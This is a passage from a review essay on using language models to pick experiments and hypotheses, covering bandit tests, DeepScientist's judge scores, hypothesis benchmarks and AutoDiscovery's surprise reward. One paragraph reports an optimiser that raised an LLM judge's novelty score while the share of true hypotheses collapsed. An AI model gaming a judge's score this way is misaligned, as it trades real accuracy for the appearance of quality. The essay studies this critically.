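| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

UCB1's regret is 0.15 regardless of what the actions are called. The rewards in this test have no noise, so trying each action once would reveal the best one. When the names were swapped, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the action called "Highest", although it had the lowest reward. Gemini was more robust in this test, but in a version about recommending clothes, swapping descriptive names raised its regret from 0.07 to 0.56.

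This fits the results from cell experiments. When names are a good guide to rewards, as gene names often are, a model can do well with little exploration. Relying on names this way would hurt it where the accepted biology is wrong, which is where an experiment could be especially valuable. The three models are fairly small, though, and stronger ones may be harder to mislead.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, making the rewards −25, −50 and −75. Shifting every reward equally would not change UCB1's choices, but it made the language models explore much more, probably because a negative number looks like a failure.

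### Reading a record and suggesting candidates

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. For exploitation, they gave a model a finished record of rewards and asked it for the best action. With five actions and no context, GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to get worse as the record grew. Older models may therefore have failed in some cases because they couldn't read a simple table of results, but this is less likely to explain failures in newer models.

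Contextual problems were harder. In one puzzle, the context described objects in a room, and the reward depended on both the objects and the action. Linear regression picked the best action about 70% of the time, even though the rewards did not follow a linear formula. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse, even with summaries of the record. Choosing genes resembles this puzzle more than the simple one, because the model has to infer the value of untested genes from the results for tested ones.

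The models were more useful for exploration when there were too many possible actions to list. One task was to choose a title for a paper, given its abstract. Harris and Slivkins had a model suggest a few candidates, which an ordinary bandit algorithm could then test. This worked much better than picking candidates without a language model.

### A research loop against repeated first attempts

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that follows the scientific method. It states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes a program, tests it and compares the result with the prediction. Its task was to write software that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The agent's program scored 0.842 on average for 132 proteins and ran 11 times as fast as STREME, a widely used tool that scored 0.803.

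Smith then tested whether the loop was responsible for the results. In a preregistered comparison, he ran ten versions of it against a much simpler method, in which the same model writes complete programs from scratch and the best one is kept. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the simple method. The full loop did worse than the simple method and used seven to eight times as many tokens. On a separate set of genomic data, the best program from any loop and the best from the simple method scored within 0.002 of each other.

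Smith concludes that such agents sample, select and recombine what they learned in training, and do not reason beyond it. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task, especially one that people have worked on for over thirty years. The best of the ten versions was also a loop, though a minimal one that gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. Smith expects repeated cycles to help more when the feedback comes from laboratory experiments. The outcome of a new experiment can't be in the training data, whereas good methods for finding DNA patterns probably are.

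### Getting value from a reward that the model ignores

Even Smith's simple method depends on the measured reward to choose the best program, but more attempts bring diminishing returns. If the values of programs follow a normal distribution and the test is exact, going from 100 independent attempts to 1,000 improves the best one by only 0.73 standard deviations on average. That may be worthwhile if a test takes seconds, but it rarely is if a test takes weeks.

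Selection does not help in the gene search, where the goal is to find many hits on a fixed budget. The zero-shot agent finds 20.4 hits no matter how accurate the measurements are, because the measurements never affect which genes it tests. A better reward would make its list of hits more reliable but would not make the search more efficient.

Another program can use the reward instead of the language model. Gupta and colleagues had a language model name five genes in each round, and a program filled the batch with the untested genes most similar to them. With Claude Sonnet 4, this method averaged 90.7 hits, compared with 58.6 when the same model chose whole batches and 48.1 when the program started from five random genes. The model's suggestions helped, although the linear UCB rule did nearly as well without them.

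Edwards and colleagues trained a small neural network on the 1,349 earlier experiments to choose genes based on feedback. During training, its reward in each round was the number of hits it found minus the number found by a copy that could not see the results. If the network found 11 hits and the copy 7, the reward was 4, so prior knowledge alone earned no reward. The trained network scored 4.83, compared with 4.29 for a version whose reward was the final score. Scores were highest when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol chose genes for the first three rounds and the network chose for the other seven. Both combinations scored 5.67, while the two language models on their own scored 4.71 and 4.81.

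## DeepScientist's scores for untested ideas

In the cell experiments, each reward came after a test. Many research systems also need a score before the test, to decide which of a language model's many ideas to try. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks an LLM for this score.

### Adding up three opinions

DeepScientist treats research as Bayesian optimisation. Every possible method has a true value, and the only way to learn it is to write the code and run the experiment. The surrogate model, which predicts these values, is an LLM judge instead of a Gaussian process. The judge reads the system's memory of papers, earlier ideas and results, from which a search program picks 15 records if the whole would be too long. It then gives each new idea three whole numbers from 0 to 100, for utility (v_u), quality (v_q) and exploration value (v_e). The system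 tests the idea with the highest value of

w_u v_u + w_q v_q + κ v_e

Weng and colleagues call this rule UCB. The first two terms stand for exploitation and the third for exploration. They set all three weights to 1 throughout. Here are two ideas with invented scores:

| Idea | Utility | Quality | Exploration value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 30 | 195 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 85 | 210 |

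The system picks B, although the judge predicts that A will be better. A coding agent then implements B in a copy of the best existing method's code and runs it. The system adds the result to its memory, and if B beats the existing method, it runs further experiments and writes a paper.

### Why this is not a confidence bound

The bonuses in UCB1 and LinUCB depend on past tries and shrink as evidence comes in. DeepScientist's exploration value is the judge's opinion and isn't calculated from a count or variance.

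Suppose the 85 were a real bonus that is divided by the square root of the number of tests of that kind of idea. After a second test, it would fall to about 60. With the same utility and quality, the next idea of that kind would score 185, and the system would choose A. In DeepScientist, the judge scores that next idea afresh. Its input may include B's failure, and it may lower the exploration value, but it can also give 85 again, and then the system tests another idea like B.

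DeepScientist's judge can also underrate a good idea. If it gives the idea 40 on all three scales, nothing in the formula will ever raise the idea's score. In UCB1, the bonus for a neglected option slowly grows, so the algorithm eventually returns to every option.

The regret bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1 assumes that an action's true average nearly always lies below its estimate plus bonus, and that the bonus shrinks with more tries. Neither property is guaranteed when an LLM makes up the numbers, so the bound does not apply. The rule may still work well, but only experiments can show that.

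With all the weights at 1, the system ranks ideas by the sum of the three scores, so the exploration term has no special role. It could still dominate by accident. If the judge keeps utility and quality within a narrow range, as LLM judges often do, such as 75 to 85, but spreads exploration value from 20 to 90, then exploration value will determine most choices.

The exploration score may also measure novelty more than uncertainty. One of DeepScientist's tasks was to speed up text generation by language models. Weng and colleagues write that combining DeepScientist's method with an established technique would likely have brought larger gains, but that the exploration assessment steers the system away from such combinations, which they consider engineering, not science. That preference is defensible, but a UCB bonus is supposed to help the learner find higher rewards, and here the exploration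 score likely led the system to give up some speed for a different goal.

*Large Discovery Models* (2026) calls LLMs' self-assessments an unreliable measure of uncertainty, especially for novel candidates. It uses the LLM to propose and refine designs, but instead gets predictions and their uncertainty from a statistical surrogate model, as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The exploration bonus then depends on data again, though the surrogate needs a way to measure how similar two ideas are.

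### From 5,000 ideas to 21 successes

Weng and colleagues ran DeepScientist for about a month on 16 graphics processors. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas and Claude Opus 4 wrote the code. The three tasks were detecting AI-written text, identifying which of several cooperating AI agents had caused a failure, and speeding up text generation. A test succeeded if the new method beat the existing one. The last column is calculated from their counts.

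| Task | Ideas | Tested | Successes | Success rate | Chance that 100 such tests all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detection | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% | 31% |
| Failure attribution | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| Faster generation | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% | 53% |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% | |

Some of the successes were large. Accuracy in failure attribution rose from 16.67% to 47.46% on one half of the benchmark and from 12.07% to 29.31% on the other. In text detection, the AUROC (the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one) rose from 0.800 to 0.863. In the ICLR 2026 version of *DeepScientist*, Weng and colleagues compare those two weeks of progress with three years of human research. Generation speed rose only 1.9%, from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second, and a gain that small, picked from 312 attempts, could be partly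 noise.

Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task to check the selection rule. The success rate was "effectively zero", so they concluded that selection is essential.

For two of the tasks, the failure of all 100 random ideas is hardly any evidence that the selection rule works. If random ideas were exactly as good as selected ones, all 100 would still fail about a third of the time in text detection and about half the time in faster generation. Failure attribution is the only task where selected ideas succeeded often enough to make zero successes among random ideas surprising, so it provides nearly all of the support for the selection rule.

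The samples are also too small to rule out many missed successes. If "effectively zero" means none in 300, the true success rate among random ideas could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the 3,771 ideas that DeepScientist never tested would include up to 38 successes, more than it found.

Even where selection clearly helped, the reason is uncertain. Experts examined 300 failed tests and found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors. If that share holds for all the failures, about 650 tests gave no evidence about the idea being tested, and the success rate among the rest was nearly 5%. A judge could therefore raise the success rate just by favouring ideas that are easy to code. Faulty code could also mislead the judge later, since the judge reads about past failures before scoring new ideas.

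The successes also depend on one another. In text detection, DeepScientist first fixed a statistical weakness in the existing method, then built two further methods on that fix. A judge that has read about one success can find the next by favouring similar ideas, which takes less foresight than recognising the first. The exploration score's contribution is also unknown, because κ was always 1 and so no run left that score out.

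A more direct check would be to see whether higher-scoring ideas succeeded more often, using the system's records of scores and outcomes for about 1,100 ideas. With 21 successes, though, only a strong relationship would be clear.

Some kind of filter makes sense regardless of these details. Generating an idea costs about $5, while testing it costs about $20 in model fees and takes about an hour of computing. Skipping 3,771 tests saved about $75,000 in fees. The whole project cost about $100,000, or $4,800 per success. Weng and colleagues consider the approach impractical where each test is expensive, as in drug synthesis.

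### Two sets of reviews for the same five papers

DeepScientist wrote papers about five of its methods. DeepReviewer, an automated reviewer, gave them an average rating of 5.90 out of 10, where 5 is a borderline reject and 6 a borderline accept. Three of DeepScientist's authors had helped build DeepReviewer. Three human experts gave the papers an average of 5.00. DeepReviewer would have accepted three of the five papers, but none averaged more than 5.67 from the human experts.

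| Average score | DeepReviewer | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (1–10) | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| Soundness (1–4) | 2.90 | 2.27 |
| Presentation (1–4) | 2.90 | 2.53 |
| Contribution (1–4) | 2.90 | 2.40 |

The gap is widest for soundness. The human reviewers liked the ideas but complained of too few benchmarks, missing comparisons and too little analysis of why the methods worked. The reviewers' average score is still close to the 5.08 average for human-written submissions to ICLR 2025.

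DeepReviewer gave papers from five other AI systems lower average scores, between 2.33 and 4.63, and Weng and colleagues use the scores to rank DeepScientist first. But the human experts read only DeepScientist's papers, so we don't know whether DeepReviewer overrates the other systems' papers by as much. Five papers are also too few to measure DeepReviewer's bias precisely, and it rates finished papers rather than untested ideas.

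### Hypotheses with known answers

Measuring how well LLMs judge untested ideas requires many ideas whose truth is known. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, got them from two public tables of finished experiments. They preregistered the main tests, writing down the criteria before collecting the data.

The first table, NAS-Bench-201, lists the measured accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three datasets. The networks share a layout with six connections, each of which carries one of five operations. A hypothesis states that a change to one connection helps more, or less, when a certain connection carries a certain operation. To check it, a program computes for each dataset

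d = (average effect of the change where the condition holds) − (average effect where it does not)

The hypothesis is true if d has the stated sign and a size of at least 2 percentage points on all three datasets. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true. The second table, HPOBench, covers training settings for a simple neural network. Its threshold is 0.5 points, and 41 of 296 hypotheses are true.

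Some hypotheses narrowly miss a cut-off like this. One was that a particular 3×3 convolution (an operation that combines neighbouring pixels) helps less when another connection is missing. The differences were −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 points, and the hypothesis counts as false because the first difference missed the cut-off by 0.07 points.

Yang and Shi also had other LLMs rate every possible hypothesis without seeing the data, then adjusted these ratings so that they matched the truth on average over the whole table. The near miss got 97%. The score for a set of hypotheses is

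R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. R is therefore the number of true hypotheses beyond what the panel expected.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the hypotheses, and two other Claude models formed the panel. In the simplest version, Sonnet wrote ten hypotheses in one go. In the others, it wrote 30, and a second step kept ten. The selection rule asked Sonnet to keep those it rated at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. These are the averages for NAS-Bench-201, with the panel's expectation worked out from the other two columns:

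| How the ten were chosen | True | Expected by the panel | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.10 |
| At random from 30 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1.32 |
| Likeliest ten of 30 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.91 |
| By the selection rule from 30 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.87 |

The rule raised R by 1.77 compared with writing ten hypotheses directly, and slightly more of the hypotheses were true. The panel underestimated how many of the selected hypotheses were true by almost three in ten, although its ratings were right on average over all 1,740. Good calibration over a whole pool of ideas does not guarantee good calibration for the ones a system selects. Here the selected hypotheses did better than their ratings because the rule favored ideas that the panel doubted. Selecting the highest of a set of noisy scores usually produces the opposite error.

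The gain is uncertain. Its 90% interval is 1.30 to 2.25 if only the variation between runs is counted. But the 240 selected hypotheses included only 93 different ones, and allowing for these repeats widens the interval to 0.38 to 3.30. Without the ten hypotheses that contributed most, the gain was 0.07. The largest contribution came from avoiding the near miss described above, which Sonnet often proposed when it wrote ten hypotheses directly. Yang and Shi noticed the rule only after looking through 19 evaluations of different set-ups, though they then confirmed it in new runs. They tested the full procedure with one model on one table. When they applied the rule to hypotheses from GPT-6 Astra, it helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

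Sonnet also didn't seem to follow the rule as written. When asked separately, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the hypotheses it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. The selection step worked better than chance, but Sonnet's stated probabilities don't explain why.

### How far off the ratings were

Before the adjustment, a model's ratings could rank hypotheses well but be poor as probabilities, or the reverse. Given one true and one false hypothesis from NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra rated the true one higher about 91% of the time, compared with about 67% for Claude Haiku 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra put the average chance of no consistent effect at 24%, while 77% of cases had none under the 2-point rule. Haiku's average of 70% was much closer. The instructions may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's error, since they asked about a "practically meaningful" margin without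 giving a number. With a 1-point threshold, 52% of cases would have no consistent effect, which is still more than twice GPT-6 Astra's estimate.

How the question is asked can also distort the scores. Yang and Shi first asked only for the chance that an effect was higher under the condition, and took the remainder as the chance that it was lower. A model that assigns 20% to higher, 10% to lower and 70% to no difference then appears to assign 80% to lower. As a result, no true "lower" hypothesis could count as surprising, although more than half of the true hypotheses were of that kind. Under this faulty score, Claude models seemed to produce better hypotheses after reading experimental results, and three preregistered stages confirmed this apparent improvement before an outside audit found the mistake.

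With the corrected score, reading results helped in some cases and hurt in others. When Sonnet read 100 real results before writing, its share of true hypotheses fell from 79% to 45% on NAS-Bench-201. Each result came from a single network, and Sonnet generalised from it too readily. GPT-6 Astra's share fell from 69% to 50% on the same benchmark but rose from 89% to 94% on HPOBench. This matters for DeepScientist because its exploration score can shrink sensibly only if the judge interprets past tests correctly.

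Yang and Shi also let an optimiser rewrite the procedure to raise an LLM judge's combined score for novelty and quality. The new procedure banned the two kinds of hypothesis that were most often true, because "experts find them obvious". With Claude Opus 5.5 on HPOBench, the judge's score rose from 8.17 to 9.96 out of 20, while the share of true hypotheses fell from 90% to 42%. Across three models and both tables, the share fell by 46% to 68%. These results come from one optimiser run, so they show that the loss can happen but not how often. DeepScientist's judge scores ideas on similar qualities, but DeepScientist then tests the chosen ideas, so an overrated idea wastes a test rather than becoming a false finding.

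### Citations and expert preferences as the answer key

Most research ideas have no table in which to look up the answer, so *TastyBench* uses citations instead. It took papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them down to 38 that proposed new algorithms. It ranked these by citation velocity, the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citations over time. An LLM summarized each paper's main idea without the results, and a judge model chose between pairs of summaries. The judge's score is the correlation between the ranking from its choices and the ranking by citation velocity.

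Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when prompted to predict citations. Longer summaries hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. The authors treat 0.525 as a rough lower bound for superhuman judgement and conclude that the models fall short of it. But no human has taken the test, and even with all 38 papers, the 95% interval around 0.525 would run from about 0.25 to 0.72.

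The larger problem is that a paper may collect citations because its authors are famous or had the computing power for an impressive experiment. Every paper in the set was also a published success, so the test can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail, which is most of what DeepScientist's judge has to do. Rewarding a system for expected citations would push it towards fashionable topics and away from careful experiments that might find nothing.

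*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often a model agrees with the preferences of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test keeps only judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and guessing would give 50%. Preferences can be collected before anyone runs an experiment, whereas citations take a year or more to build up. However, researchers who agree about a proposal can still be wrong about how it will turn out.

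## AutoDiscovery's reward for changed beliefs

AutoDiscovery rewards a test when the result changes a language model's belief, whereas DeepScientist's judge scores ideas before anyone tests them. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (*AutoDiscovery*, 2025) built the system at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst for open-ended research, in which the user supplies a dataset but no question. With no target score to improve, the system needs another way to decide which findings to follow up.

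A group of LLM agents proposes a hypothesis, writes Python code to test it on the dataset and interprets the output. One hypothesis about a dataset on freshwater fish was that neighbouring river basins in South America have similar rates of evolution. A test takes 75 seconds on average because the data already exist.

### From repeated answers to a belief

AutoDiscovery measures a belief by querying a language model n times about whether the hypothesis is true and counting the "true" answers, k₀. The answers can differ because the model's output is partly random. After the test, AutoDiscovery repeats the n queries with the results in the prompt and counts the new "true" answers, k₁.

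It then represents each belief as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. The two beliefs are

before: Beta( 1 + k₀, 1 + n − k₀ )

after: Beta( 1 + k₀ + k₁, 1 + (n − k₀) + (n − k₁) )

Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

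D(after ‖ before) = ∫ p_after(θ) ln[ p_after(θ) / p_before(θ) ] dθ

It is zero if the curves are identical. The original search doesn't use this number directly. It gives a reward of 1 if the mean moves from one side of 50% to the other, and 0 otherwise. A mean that moves to or from exactly 50% also counts. Here are four examples with n = 10:

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
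|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.545 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.455 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0 |

In the second row, seven of the ten answers after the test are "true", but the mean stays below 50% because the second distribution pools both sets of answers, so its mean is close to the average of 20% and 70%. A model that starts with two "true" answers needs at least eight after the test to earn the reward, and a model that starts with none needs all ten.

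Agarwal and colleagues pool the model's answers from before and after it sees the evidence, because the new answers alone don't reflect its earlier belief. When they asked GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan, its belief averaged 0.96. After they added 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as would be expected with no prior belief. Pooling gave 0.74. However, pooling gives the old and new answers equal weight, whether the evidence comes from 50 people or 50,000. The researchers also choose the number of answers (30 for GPT-4o and 8 for o4-mini), and asking the same model more often narrows the curve without adding evidence.

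A revision in February 2026 changed several of these choices. The model now picks one of five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because yes-or-no answers exaggerate moderate beliefs. It can also decline to comment. The reward now grows with the change in the mean, so a result just short of the threshold still earns some reward. Users can give the evidence more weight. If the new answers in the second row counted double, the mean would be 17/32, or 0.53, and the result would cross 50%.

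### Searching a tree of hypotheses

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To extend a branch, a language model reads the hypotheses and results along it and proposes the next one. A UCB-style rule chooses the branch by comparing scores of the form

UCT(H) = S(H) / N(H) + C √( 2 ln N(parent) / N(H) )

where S(H) is the number of surprises in the branch that starts at hypothesis H, N(H) is the number of visits to that branch, and C sets how much the search explores. Unlike DeepScientist's exploration score, this bonus depends on a count and shrinks with every visit. The original version also limited how many new hypotheses could grow from one point, so that the search would return to several promising branches.

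A surprising result adds to the score of every hypothesis above it in the tree, so an unsurprising test can gain credit later if it leads to a surprising one. The enzyme laboratory's buffer control could not gain credit this way in a plain contextual bandit.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the search on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per run. It came first on 17 datasets and found 5–29% more surprising results than the alternatives, which included independent proposals, one long chain of hypotheses, and a greedy search that always extended the most rewarding branch. But when o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, the greedy search did just as well, so the benefit of exploring depends on the model.

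These counts use the same measure of belief that the search is designed to change. They are good evidence that the search finds results that change this measure, but they don't show that the results are valuable.

### What people found surprising

As an outside check, Agarwal and colleagues used Prolific, an online recruitment service, to recruit people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. Three people rated each of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets. Participants read about a dataset, said how familiar they were with its field, and then rated 20 hypotheses. They took a median of 20 minutes, about a minute per hypothesis.

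The hypotheses came from searches with four rewards. One was Bayesian surprise, and the other three came from asking the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Reward in the search | Surprising to people | Average interest (0–1) | Average usefulness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
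| Model's rating of interest | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Two-thirds of the discoveries that AutoDiscovery scored as surprising also surprised people, a far larger share than with any other reward. The figure was 62% among those who knew the field best, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result. But the "experts" had technical degrees and did not necessarily work on the dataset's subject.

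Survey participants reported how strongly they believed each hypothesis, but were not asked whether the result surprised them. A result apparently counted as "surprising" if the participant's belief disagreed with the test, which would include cases where the participant was right and the test was wrong.

People found the hypotheses from the surprise search no more interesting or useful than the others (last two columns). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Alternatively, the reward may have raised surprise without raising scientific value.

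In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) tested the value of claims more directly. They ran AutoDiscovery and four other systems, including their own, on 40 data-analysis tasks with the same language model and 40 code executions per task. An LLM judge scored each final claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and on how much it added to a basic first analysis. 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims scored at least 4 on both, compared with 12.3% for a plain coding agent and 24.5% for StatefulDiscovery, which keeps a record of competing hypotheses and the evidence for each.

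The difference between AutoDiscovery and the plain agent could be due to chance, and 40 executions are far fewer than the 500 hypotheses of the original runs. Still, the comparison provides little evidence that searching for surprises produces more valuable claims.

### Errors, flukes and expected results

Suppose a dataset uses 999 to mark a missing body weight, and the program treats it as a real weight. The analysis then finds that exercise makes people much heavier. The model's belief in this claim goes from low to high after the test, so the error earns the same reward as a real discovery, and the search is more likely to return to that branch.

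AutoDiscovery has agents that check the code's output and send faulty experiments back. In a manual check of 175 experiments on one dataset, annotators judged 98% of the implementations faithful to the plan. However, the annotators had helped write the paper, and according to the paper they saw the plan, the analysis and a review summary, but not the code.

Even a low error rate can matter because the reward selects for surprising results, which faulty tests may produce more often than sound ones. Suppose 10 of 500 tests (2%) are faulty, and eight of those give surprising results, compared with 20% of the 490 sound tests. Then 8 of the 106 surprising results, or 7.5%, come from errors.

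Chance correlations are probably a bigger problem. Suppose 400 of the 500 hypotheses are false and the model doubts them all. With the usual 5% significance threshold, about 20 will look true by chance. Of the 100 true hypotheses, suppose the model doubts 20 and believes 80, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The tests confirm 16 of the doubted hypotheses but miss 16 of the believed ones. If the model takes every result at face value, there are 52 surprises, and only 16 of them are correct.

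These numbers are invented, but the misses matter because Agarwal and colleagues found more surprises against hypotheses than in favour of them. In some of those cases, the effect may be real but the dataset too small to show it. Surprises are also easy to find in large numbers. A simple program that ran basic statistics on up to a million subsets of a dataset found an average of 109 different surprises.

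The best protection is to test a surprising result on new data, and Ai2 (2026) reports a case in which this worked. Researchers had long thought that invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer, provokes little immune response, but in a public dataset AutoDiscovery found signs of more immune activity than expected. Ai2 and the health system Providence then found the same pattern in a separate group of patients and saw immune cells around the tumours in laboratory samples. Researchers had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with the system by late May (Ai2, *Introducing AutoDiscovery*, 2026), but the success rate is unknown.

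Important results also go unrewarded if the model expected them. The last row of the belief table could describe a large trial confirming that a drug saves lives. The model gave nine "true" answers out of ten before the trial, so the trial earns no reward, although doctors may have been waiting for it before prescribing the drug. A test that measures the size of a known effect has the same problem, since the model already believed the effect exists.

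A model with little knowledge of a field gets rewards too easily. In the third row of the table, the model starts undecided and one extra "true" answer earns a full reward, although the Bayesian surprise is only 0.13. The second row has ten times as much surprise but gets no reward. The revised reward removes this inconsistency, but a result that specialists already know can still count as surprising for the model.

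Ai2 describes a case that may be partly of this kind. AutoDiscovery found that breast cancers with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA have TP53 mutations less often than chance would predict. The model's belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the oncologists who worked with the system found the result striking. But published counts already showed the pattern. *S100a4 upregulation in Pik3caH1047R;Trp53R270H;MMTV-Cre-driven mammary tumors promotes metastasis*, a study of tumours in mice, had also reported human data in which 49% of breast cancers with a PIK3CA mutation had TP53 mutations, compared with 62% of all breast cancers.

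The mouse study took the overlap as a sign that the mutations may work together, whereas Ai2 suggests that they may be redundant or that cells with both may die. A change of belief about the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Taking earlier findings into account

AutoDiscovery compares each result with what the model believed before the search began. Suppose it unexpectedly finds that fish evolve faster in cold rivers, then tests whether they also do so in mountain rivers, which are mostly cold. The prompt doesn't include the first result, so the model rates the second hypothesis as unlikely too. Confirming that hypothesis earns another reward, even though the first result had already made it likely.

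Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. Before asking the model for its initial belief about a hypothesis, they show it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and what it believed about each after the test. They count a result as surprising if the model's average answer then moves by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

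In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the old method counted 85.1 surprises on average, and the new one counted 31.8 fewer. Agarwal and colleagues describe this net drop as identifying 37.5% of the surprises as spurious. The new method removed 53.5% of the old surprises but added new ones, equal in number to 16% of the old total, because earlier findings had led the model to predict the wrong result. "Spurious" here means predictable from earlier findings, so the method does not detect errors or flukes, and the model uses an earlier finding as evidence even if it was a fluke.

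Experts in neuroscience and social science checked 50 hypotheses in each field, along with the five most similar earlier findings. They changed their own beliefs in about half of the cases. Of the 76 hypotheses AutoDiscovery counted as surprising, they judged earlier findings informative for 21, or 28%. This supports the general idea, though the details of the study, including the number of experts, have not yet been published.

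When the new measure was used as the search reward, the search tested different hypotheses but found nearly the same number of surprises by that measure. One likely reason is that the reward only helped choose a branch. The search then picked at random from the untested hypotheses there.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed that last step:

- They drop a hypothesis if earlier findings already shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
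- They prefer hypotheses that are unlike those already tested.
- They remove duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

In runs of 500 hypotheses, these changes produced about 41 more surprises by the new measure, a gain of 31%. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain. With the changes in place, the old reward did about as well as the new one, so selecting candidates better mattered more than changing the reward.

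Repeating a surprising test is a good way to catch a fluke, but the changes discourage repeats. The model now predicts the same result, and the search is likely to discard the repeat as a duplicate. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when there is stronger or conflicting evidence.

### Choosing tests that separate hypotheses

AutoDiscovery measures how much a belief changed after a test. A system can also estimate beforehand how much each possible test would teach it. The standard measure is information gain, which is the average Bayesian surprise over all possible outcomes y of an experiment x:

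IG(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · D( beliefs after y ‖ beliefs now )

Suppose exactly one of four equally likely hypotheses is true. A test that splits them into two pairs always yields 1 bit of information, because it rules out half of them. A test that singles out one hypothesis yields 2 bits if that hypothesis is true, which happens a quarter of the time, and about 0.42 bits otherwise, for an average of 0.81 bits. A reward for surprise scores the second test higher whenever the hypothesis it singles out is true, even though the first test yields more information on average.

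The calculation requires a list of hypotheses, their probabilities and their predictions. *LLM-AutoSciLab* has language models write the list and skips the probabilities. A small model proposes many candidate laws, and a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis, several alternatives and a range of possible experiments. The system then runs the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most. For example, two laws for an enzyme may both predict that the reaction speeds up as its raw material becomes more concentrated, but one predicts that the rate then levels off and the other that it falls. In that case, the system should test a high concentration.

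After each test, the system refits the laws to random resamples of its data. If the same law keeps fitting, the system then measures that law's constants more precisely.

The tests use simulators with a hidden law, so answers can be checked against it. On NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws, LLM-AutoSciLab found the correct form of 67.6% of the laws. Bayesian experimental design, which typically maximises information gain, found 11.1%, and the best of the other methods found 24.5%. The Bayesian method also lacked the language model's hypotheses, so this comparison doesn't show that disagreement is a better criterion than information gain. However, LLM-AutoSciLab did substantially worse without its rule for choosing experiments.

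The results on enzyme reactions are much closer, at 35.1% for LLM-AutoSciLab and 31.6% for Bayesian design. The published percentages imply that the two methods were tested on different numbers of problems. They fit 57 problems for LLM-AutoSciLab, 21 of them hard, and 38 for Bayesian design, three of them hard. On the easy and medium problems, LLM-AutoSciLab solved 11 of 36 and Bayesian design solved 12 of 35.

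Disagreement between two laws' predictions is especially useful in the simulators because they return exact measurements. In a real laboratory, a test can't separate two laws if their predicted rates differ by less than the measurement error.

A hidden law also makes it possible to check whether a changed belief is more accurate. In the first row of the belief table, the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.545, and AutoDiscovery gives a reward of 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The squared error of the belief falls from 0.56 to 0.21 if the hypothesis is true, but rises from 0.06 to 0.30 if it is false.

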